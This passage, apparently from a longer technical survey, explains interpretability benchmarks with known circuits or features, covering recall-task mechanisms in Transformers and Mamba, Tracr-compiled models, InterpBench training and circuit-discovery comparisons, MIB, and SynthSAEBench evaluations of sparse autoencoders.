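Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used recall tasks to examine how models find the answer. They trained six architectures from scratch, mostly with two layers, on sequences of 32 key-value pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention reached 100% accuracy, Based (which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute) 99%, and the state space model Mamba 91%. The others did much worse, with Hyena, a gated-convolution model, reaching about 30%.

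A model could solve the task in two ways:

- With induction, the first layer copies information about each key to the value after it. The second layer then finds the value that carries the right key.
- With direct retrieval, a single layer brings the answer to the final query, without first storing each pair at its value.

To distinguish them, the researchers replaced the relevant key with another, which made the right answer unlikely. They then restored the original activation at a single token before the second layer and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. The score is like the one for patched edges in TinySQL, but uses probabilities instead of logit differences. A score of 0 means none of the lost probability returned, and 1 means all of it did. A high score at the value indicates induction, because the first layer has already stored the pair there. A high score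 at the query means the first layer has already retrieved the answer.

Among three of the best models, attention and Based used induction, while Mamba used direct retrieval. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. A separate experiment with one-layer models supports this finding. Attention and Based failed, as expected, since induction needs two layers, but Mamba reached 96%, higher than with two layers.

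Because keys and values are always adjacent in this task, a model could rely on position alone. Aryaman Arora and colleagues therefore designed Associative Treecall, which generates strings from a PCFG. The last symbol that each rule produces is the "parent" of the others, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. With the rules A → x B y and B → z w, the string is "x z w y". The parent of z is the adjacent w, but the parent of x is y, three places away.

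The architectures mostly kept their mechanisms on this task, but their ranking changed. In a setting with 20 different symbols and long rules, the largest Mamba model reached 92% and the largest attention model 81%. Using induction did not guarantee better generalisation. When the researchers held out 20% of the question-answer pairs from training, attention scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. Mamba generalised to some extent, but less well, and some models that used induction generalised poorly.

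Further experiments on the original recall task showed that Mamba depends on a short convolution that mixes each token with a few before it. The researchers retrained the model with different versions of this convolution. Mamba failed when the convolution was missing or covered only the current token, and its accuracy jumped when the convolution also covered the previous token. The researchers could not intervene inside Mamba's mixing layer because its optimised code did not expose the intermediate values.

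## Models whose circuit is known in advance

Aryaman Arora and colleagues had to infer from interventions which mechanism each of their recall models had learned. To check whether interventions find the right mechanism, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know. They can compile such a model from a program, or train one under constraints that make it follow a chosen algorithm.

### From a program to a transformer

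Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length from them. It has two main kinds of operation:

- Elementwise operations compute a value at each position from other values at that position, as an MLP does.
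- Select and aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

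```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the program works as follows:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions marked by `prevs` | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two layers. The MLP in the first layer computes `is_x` and writes it into the residual stream. In the second layer, the attention head's queries and keys divide its attention equally among the marked positions, so its output is the average of `is_x` over them. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing, and exist only because every layer needs both parts.

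The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable, so a researcher can see each variable's value at any point in the model. The circuit is also known for certain. It consists of one MLP and one attention head, so a discovery method should find those two components and the edges that connect them to the input, the output and each other.

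RASP programs are hard to write because the language has no ordinary loops. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to generate them with language models. With 20 example programs in the prompt and five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. These results are probably a poor guide to current models. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and published 121 programs with their compiled transformers.

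### Why compiled models are poor stand-ins

Compiled models are much too easy to interpret. They consist mostly of zeros, have no superposition, and use only a small part of their activations for the task. A method could find the circuit in the running-fraction model just by picking out the components with nonzero output, but that approach would be useless in a language model.

Lindner and colleagues list other differences between compiled and trained models. In compiled models, each variable lines up with individual dimensions of the residual stream, which rarely happens in trained models. A RASP selector either marks a position or doesn't, so it can't express graded attention. RASP also can't describe components that only make a certain next word more or less likely, which are common in language models. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.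 Thurnherr and Scheurer consider their models suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, so that the compressed model would reproduce the original output and the original state after each layer. The running-fraction model needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to do the task equally well. With 8 dimensions, the variables needed for the task mostly kept their own dimensions, the positions were stored in overlapping directions, and the compression dropped the irrelevant tokens "a", "b" and "c".

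Compression worked less well for a sorting program. The compressed model was almost always correct, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original compiled model was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed model seemed to store the position to which a token would move as a single number, whereas the compiled model uses one dimension for each possible position. Even this limited training had changed how the model worked, so the program no longer described it exactly and the circuit was no longer known with certainty.

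### Training a model to follow a chosen circuit

For their benchmark InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer and use the training to keep the algorithm fixed. InterpBench builds on interchange intervention training, a method by Atticus Geiger and others that trains a network so that interventions on it have specified effects. Weiss and colleagues had done something similar when they trained a transformer to imitate a RASP program's attention patterns as well as its answers.

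The builder starts with a high-level model M_H, such as a compiled Tracr model, and decides which components of the new model M_L should carry each of its variables. If V_H is a variable, Π(V_H) stands for the components assigned to it. Training makes the same swap in both models and penalises any difference in their outputs:

L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(M_H, base, source, V_H), IntInv(M_L, base, source, Π(V_H)))

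Suppose the base input is "x a c x", the source is "a x c c", and the variable is `is_x`. When `is_x` takes its values from the source (0, 1, 0, 0), the program outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The new model has to output the same fractions when the MLP assigned to `is_x` takes its activations from the source.

This loss can miss components outside the circuit that affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the function 3x + 2 and a model with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit component could compute 3x + 2 while the others compute x and −x, and the model outputs the sum of all three. The answer is always right because x and −x cancel out. It is also right when the circuit component's value is swapped. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the high-level model requires. But the component that computes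 x still affects the output. If its value comes from the source, the sum is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. Training never makes this swap, so it never penalises the component.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss, which swaps a component V_L that has no assigned variable and requires the output to stay correct:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_base, IntInv(M_L, base, source, V_L))

where y_base is the correct output for the base input. In the example, the output of 8 now has a squared error of 9, so training pushes the component towards a constant value. It doesn't have to be zero. The circuit component could compute 3x + 1 while another component always outputs 1, and no swap would reveal it.

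A third loss rewards ordinary correct answers. Training of the 16 main models continued until, on validation data, the model's output matched the high-level model's output after every swap of assigned components and stayed the same after every swap of unassigned components. Training took 1 to 8 hours per model on one graphics processor.

InterpBench has 86 models, 85 of which follow compiled programs. Of those programs, 59 come from TracrBench and 26 from GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues added 69 of the models after their main evaluation, and these score between about 99.6% and 100% on the two criteria. The team gave the new models up to four heads per layer, instead of the one or two usual in compiled models, so that some heads would be outside the circuit.

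The remaining model does indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". It follows a simplified version of a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. One step finds where the repeated name first appeared, another passes this on, and the last raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. Each step is assigned a whole layer, so the circuit is known only down to the layer.

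The original circuit in GPT-2 small is much less certain, although many researchers use it as a reference. When Gupta and colleagues resampled components on 10,000 sentences, some outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Resampling the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed nearly every answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different discovery methods and metrics find different parts of this circuit, and that no single combination of method and metric recovers all of it.

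### Does the training work, and are the models realistic?

To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. Many components outside the circuit had large effects in models trained without the strictness loss. In models trained with it, such effects were nearly always zero, and the largest was 9%, in the running-fraction model. This slightly conflicts with the 100% criterion, perhaps because the data were new or the tolerance for numerical errors was stricter.

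To test realism, InterpBench first compares the weights of its models with those of "natural" models trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the running-fraction task, the KL divergence between the weight histograms of the natural and InterpBench models was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the natural and compiled models.

They also compared how the models behave under ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the slower method that EAP was meant to replace. ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and discarding it if the output changes by less than a threshold. They mean-ablated everything that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and recorded the models' accuracy. Across five tasks, the natural models' accuracies correlated more strongly with those of the InterpBench models (0.80) than with those of the compiled models (0.57). ACDC also usually found the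 circuit more easily in compiled models.

Models trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer to the natural ones on both tests (0.12 and 0.86). The strictness loss may make models slightly less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion. "Realistic" here means similar to a small transformer trained on one artificial task, and the tests don't compare InterpBench models with language models.

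The tasks may be a bigger limitation. In 8 of the 16 main models, every circuit component has exactly the same measured effect under mean ablation, which suggests the circuit has only one component. Many of the later tasks apply a function such as sine or square root to each number separately, and Tracr can compile these into a single MLP. Finding one MLP is a poor test of whether a method can trace information from token to token. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) judged that some of the early InterpBench tasks are pure memorisation and others don't work as intended. They considered five of the public models the most robust, including the one for running fractions. None of these five is among the eight that appear to have only one component.

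### Which methods find the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, plain EAP, EAP with integrated gradients, and two versions of subnetwork probing. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model it can switch off without changing the output. One version switches off whole components (nodes) and the other switches off edges.

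Each method's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each effect size below is the probability that ACDC's score on one random model is higher than the score of the method it is compared with on another random model.

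| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, mostly with hand-made reference circuits, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Testing on a larger set of known circuits therefore helped to distinguish them. ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing was statistically significant but negligible. EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, although 16 models are too few to show that the two are equally good.

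The paper names a test for unrelated samples, but its p-values fit a paired test. With two unrelated sets of 16 scores, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02, not the reported 0.0004. A paired test is reasonable because every method ran on the same models. The result for node-level probing would be significant with either test.

### Very small gradients

The result for EAP contradicts Syed and colleagues, who found that EAP did better than ACDC on hand-made reference circuits. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training method is partly responsible. They found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, whereas ACDC measures the effect of each change directly.

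Suppose an activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. As the activation decreases from 1, the output metric stays at 1 until the activation reaches 0.6, drops steeply to 0 by the time the activation reaches 0.4, and then stays at 0. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the metric by 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the gradient at the clean value is zero. Integrated gradients could sample the slope at ten evenly spaced points, from 0.05 to 0.95. Two of them fall on the steep part, where the slope is 5, so the average slope is 1. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −1, gives a score of −1, which equals the actual change in the metric.

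This would explain why integrated gradients helped so much, and it also means that plain EAP's low rank may partly be a product of the testbed. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, for instance by stopping the training at different points and checking whether EAP's score falls as the gradients shrink. Ordinary models can also have flat regions, so the problem may not be unique to InterpBench.

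### Mean and zero ablation on a known circuit

Because the circuit is known, Gupta and colleagues could also check which type of ablation distinguishes it from the rest of the model. They ablated one component at a time in the 16 main models. With mean ablation, ablating components outside the circuit had almost no effect, changing at most 9% of outputs. With zero ablation, half of the models had components outside the circuit that affected the output. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, zero-ablating the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs.

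Based on the published ranges, mean ablation could identify the circuit in 15 of the 16 models and zero ablation in 12. In those models, ablating any circuit component had a larger effect than ablating any component outside the circuit. In a model that detects spam words, zeroing the circuit had no effect, but zeroing a component outside it changed 10% of outputs. Without the circuit's output, the model may still have produced the right answer from the original token vectors, which stay in the residual stream.

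Constant outputs are a likely reason for the false alarms. In the 3x + 2 example, one component always outputs 1 and the circuit component computes 3x + 1. Mean ablation replaces the 1 with its average, which is also 1, so nothing changes. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, so every answer is off by 1. The constant is necessary for the right answer but carries no information about the input. The component that outputs it therefore belongs to the circuit if "circuit" means everything the model needs, but not if it means only the parts that process the input.

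These results favour mean ablation, whereas Harrasse and colleagues preferred zero ablation for TinySQL. The two findings are compatible. The strictness loss makes unused components nearly constant, which suits mean ablation, but in TinySQL even useful heads may be nearly constant, so mean ablation can overlook them. InterpBench is also biased towards mean ablation, because its models were trained to withstand swaps between inputs, which resemble mean ablation much more than zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of zero ablation may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

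Harrasse and colleagues also ran a harsher test, ablating everything outside a circuit at once. When Gupta and colleagues did this with the true circuits, the 14 classification models kept an average accuracy of 86% with mean ablation and 80% with zero ablation. The lowest scores were 63% and 53%, respectively. A completely correct circuit can therefore have a recovered accuracy of 80%.

The two models with numerical outputs did much worse. With mean ablation, the running-fraction model was 0% accurate when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. Accuracy rose to 84% at a tolerance of 0.25, but that tolerance is a quarter of the range from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can produce combinations that the model does not normally encounter. They had also trained these 16 models to withstand only one swap of an unused component at a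 time, so two such components could have learned to stand in for each other.

### Several circuits in one model

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to prevent this kind of backup. In their version of training, each unused component has a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so the model can't depend on any of them being intact. They also combined the three losses into one. The original training updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, and Anders was concerned that it was alternating between three goals. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models.

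Anders and Garriga-Alonso mainly wanted to build models with several known circuits. An InterpBench model does only one task and has too few features to require superposition, so it's of little use for testing sparse autoencoders. Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed circuits for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets match and removing repeated letters, and then trained models to do more than one task. A token at the start of the input specifies the task. Each circuit has its own attention heads, but the circuits share MLPs, which might lead to neurons that respond to unrelated things.

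Swaps between tasks could give the high-level model a token that has no meaning in its task, such as a letter from the source input when the base task involves only brackets. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones.

They published the trained models but had no time to train sparse autoencoders on them or to check whether the neurons really respond to several tasks. They also point out that if a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected variables, either the autoencoder is bad or the training didn't produce the intended circuit. InterpBench's labels identify which component carries a variable, but not which direction in the component's activations represents it.

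### A known circuit beside real language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that combines a model with a known circuit and four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks for finding circuits are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues do not test every model on every task. For example, they leave out the colour questions for GPT-2 small because it answers only 6% of them correctly.

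The real language models have no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues score faithfulness instead:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If these have logit differences of 6, 4 and −2, then f = (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

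A method can get a high f simply by keeping most of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

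CPR and CMD can disagree when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If f rises to 1.2, CPR goes up, but CMD counts the extra 0.2 as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the full model.

The table compares circuit-finding methods' area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on the model with a known circuit, which does indirect object identification (IOI), with their circuit-model distance (CMD) on two language models. All the methods except information flow routes replace activations with their values on altered prompts.

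| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI, CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, colour questions, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Plain EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
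| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Over all tasks and both faithfulness scores, Mueller and colleagues rank EAP with integrated gradients over inputs first. The version that integrates over activations is about as good on CMD but takes longer to run. Plain EAP does reasonably well here, even on the known circuit, though it did poorly on the 16 InterpBench models.

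Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 small but scores below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. Too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, but this score is far below that. However, this column comes from a single model, and even the random scores average 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in it mean little.

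In another part of MIB, researchers look inside a language model for a single variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in addition. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 and outputs 42. If that carry is replaced with the 0 from 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32. A method has to find the features that make the language model answer 32 as well when they are swapped in the same way. The score is the share of swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree. Gupta and colleagues used the same measure as a training target, but here the model learned the task through ordinary training.

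The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations from examples of the results the swaps should produce. Sparse autoencoder latents were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. For the variable that stores the position of the right answer to easy science questions, the average scores across layers in Gemma-2 were 76% for distributed alignment search, 63% for a selection of ordinary dimensions and 54% for a selection of latents. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains directly on the measure used for scoring.

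None of the methods reliably found the carried 1. Average scores ranged from 35% to 54% in Llama-3.1, and all results were at chance in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry variable at all, or may represent it in a way these methods can't find. In a model trained to follow the carrying algorithm, a low score would clearly count against the method.

Researchers have since begun to use MIB as a common standard. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's prompts for two tasks and both of MIB's faithfulness scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026) provides thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one library that connects to standard benchmarks.

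### Learning to recognise circuits

The methods above search for each circuit separately. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead used known circuits as training data. They represented each transformer as a graph of components and edges, and trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to the circuit. The network passes information along the graph, so its score for one edge can depend on other edges.

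They argue that this matters because edges interact. If two edges lead into the same component and change its input by small amounts Δm₁ and Δm₂, the effect of both changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

where Q contains the second derivatives of the output metric with respect to that input. For instance, if one edge changes the first coordinate by 0.2, the other changes the second by 0.3, and the matching entry of Q is 5, the difference is 0.2 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Methods that score every edge separately miss this.

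InterpBench had too few distinct models for this purpose, so Tan and colleagues applied its training procedure to 30 more TracrBench programs. Only 8 of the models passed their check, which suggests the procedure doesn't work reliably for every program. They used 25 models to train the network and choose its settings, and kept 16 for the final test.

On those 16, the network reached a median AUROC of 0.946, competitive with the methods from the original InterpBench comparison. Without any connections between edges, the median was still 0.926, so most of the performance didn't depend on modelling interactions. Tan and colleagues adapted a different method from research on explaining graph networks and fitted it to each transformer separately. It reached 0.950.

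The network may have learned to recognise the training procedure as well as circuits. The strictness loss makes unused components nearly constant, and the network receives each edge's activations on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. In InterpBench, an edge whose activation hardly changes between the two prompts is probably outside the circuit, but in an ordinary model the activations of many edges irrelevant to the task would still change. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with known circuits and leave tests on larger, ordinary models to future work.

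## Synthetic activations whose features are known

InterpBench's labels identify components, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find directions, so testing them properly requires activations whose feature directions are known. The surest way to get these is to generate the activations with a program instead of a language model. The program assigns a direction to every feature, selects which features are present in each sample, and adds up their directions. It can save all of this information, so researchers can compare an SAE's latents with the true features and with the samples in which each feature was present, or "fired".

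The drawback is that no model uses these activations, so they can't show whether a latent affects an output, a test that many of the latents Menon and colleagues found in their grammar models failed.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* went part of the way in 2022. The features were artificial, but small networks learned the directions. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed these values, x, into h and recovered them as x′:

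h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

For three equally important and sparse features in two dimensions, the best solution is the 120-degree triangle described earlier. A simplified calculation shows how sparse the features have to be. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability p and has the value 1 when present.

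- In the triangle, the total squared error is 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. The expected error is 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³.
- The network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. The best constant guess for the missing feature is its average, p, and the expected error is p(1 − p).

If each feature is present 5% of the time, the expected error is about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for dropping a feature. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so dropping a feature is better. The two errors are equal when each feature is present one third of the time.

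The study also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, every feature gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three together use exactly two. Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions often settled on similar simple fractions, such as 1/2 for pairs of features in opposite directions and 2/5 for pentagons.

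The directions also depended on which features occurred together. Correlated features tended to have perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions for that. When even that was impossible, two correlated features sometimes merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and that some of the geometry was probably peculiar to their toy model.

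### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Researchers who design SAEs have often tested them on their own small synthetic datasets, some with fewer than ten independent features. Results from different datasets are hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proposes a much larger standard dataset that includes features that fire together or depend on one another.

The program starts with a dictionary of 16,384 features. It gives each feature a random unit vector dᵢ in 768 dimensions, then uses gradient descent to push the vectors slightly apart. All samples use the same dictionary.

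For every sample, the program then draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature fires if gᵢ exceeds a threshold

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the feature's firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The base probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.0005. For 0.4, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25, and for 0.0005 it is Φ⁻¹(0.9995) ≈ 3.29. A draw of 0.9 would make the most common feature fire but not the rarest.

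A simple coin toss would give the same probabilities, but the normal distribution makes it easy to add correlations. The program computes

gᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼεⱼ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Here ε₁ to ε₂₅ are 25 random numbers that all the features share, and ηᵢ is specific to feature i. Features with similar weights F on the shared numbers fire together more often than they would by chance. The program sets δᵢ so that gᵢ keeps a variance of 1, which keeps the thresholds valid. In the standard configuration these correlations are weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

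A feature that fires gets a magnitude cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢε), where ε is a fresh random number. The mean μᵢ falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.

Two rules then create a hierarchy. A child feature can fire only if its parent fires, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. For instance, "dog" and "bird" might be children of "animal". If both pass their thresholds, the program keeps one at random, and if "animal" is absent, it removes both. The program also multiplies the child's magnitude by the parent's magnitude divided by the parent's mean. The standard configuration has 128 trees of 85 features each, which leaves 5,504 features outside the hierarchy.

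Because these rules remove some firings, the program raises the children's probabilities beforehand. If the parent should fire in 20% of samples and the child in 5%, the child has to pass its threshold 25% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The program also corrects approximately for competition between siblings.

The activation is the sum of everything that is left:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where b is a fixed vector of length 0.5. Suppose "animal" fires with magnitude 6, and its mean is 5. If "dog" drew a magnitude of 4, this becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. With the directions (1, 0) for "animal" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog", and ignoring b, the activation is 6 × (1, 0) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.88, 3.84). An SAE receives only these two numbers. Measuring along the "animal" direction gives 8.88 instead of 6 because the two directions overlap.

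On average, about 34 of the 16,384 features are active at once. One GPU can generate about 300,000 samples per second, and training an SAE on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes.

### How much the features overlap

To measure superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each feature's closest neighbour and average the overlaps:

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |dᵢ · dⱼ|

ρ is 0 if all directions are perpendicular, 0.5 for the triangle, and about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench. The SynthSAEBench paper estimates that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with a residual stream of about 2,300 dimensions.

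The model's width affects ρ far more than the number of features does. The pair calculate that even ten trillion features would have a ρ below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions. Features in SynthSAEBench may therefore overlap more than those in a large language model. But the estimate assumes that feature directions are random, and nobody knows how many features a real model has.

### Three scores

Since the true features are known, researchers can score an SAE's latents directly as well as its reconstructions.

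Explained variance measures how accurately the activations are reconstructed. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity, and the MCC is the average over the pairs. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 to feature 1 and 0.8 to feature 2, while latent B has 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing A with its closest feature leaves B with feature 2, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, which raises the average to 0.75.

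F1, which Karvonen and colleagues used for board games, combines precision and recall to measure whether the latents are active at the right times. SynthSAEBench treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction, counts any activation above zero as a detection, and averages the F1 values over all latents.

### Results for five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents:

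- Standard L1 penalises the sum of the latents, as in the loss given earlier.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of samples, so some samples can have more active latents than others.
- Matryoshka is a BatchTopK design in which the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the activation by themselves, as well as all 4,096 together. This encourages the first latents to represent common, general features.
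- Matching Pursuit picks one latent at a time. It chooses the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on what is left.

The team varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45. The exact scores below come from Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation page.

| Design | F1, 25 active latents | F1, 20 active latents | MCC, 25 active latents | Explained variance, 25 active latents |
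|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka has the best latents but ranks second to last on reconstruction, although it is less than two points behind JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Matching Pursuit reconstructs best, but its latents have by far the lowest F1. Standard L1 has a lower MCC than Matching Pursuit.

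Matryoshka's lead over JumpReLU on F1 depends heavily on the number of active latents. It is 0.147 with 25 active latents, but only 0.055 if each design uses the better of its two settings. Decode Research attributes the better results with 20 to feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. In the earlier example, a single latent pointing along (8.88, 3.84) could reconstruct "animal" and "dog" together. The SAE would use one fewer active latent, but its "animal" latent would not activate when a dog appeared. Matryoshka's small groups of latents make this less beneficial, since a group of 128 can't include a latent for every kind of animal.

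Even the best of these SAEs detects features much less accurately than a linear probe can. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear classifier can detect nearly all of these firings from the activations. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they learn from labels that an SAE never receives, and each has a detection threshold chosen to maximise its F1.

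### Better reconstruction from more overlap

To vary superposition, the team used between 256 and 1,536 dimensions while keeping the number of features at 16,384. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for four of the designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though Matching Pursuit's F1 and MCC fell.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits to overlaps between feature directions. When directions are crowded together, some latent always points roughly towards the part of the activation left to reconstruct, whether or not its feature is present. Matching Pursuit picks latents one by one, so it can use these accidental matches to reduce the error. A standard SAE computes all its latents at once and has less opportunity to exploit them, which may be why more elaborate designs have struggled to beat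 it.

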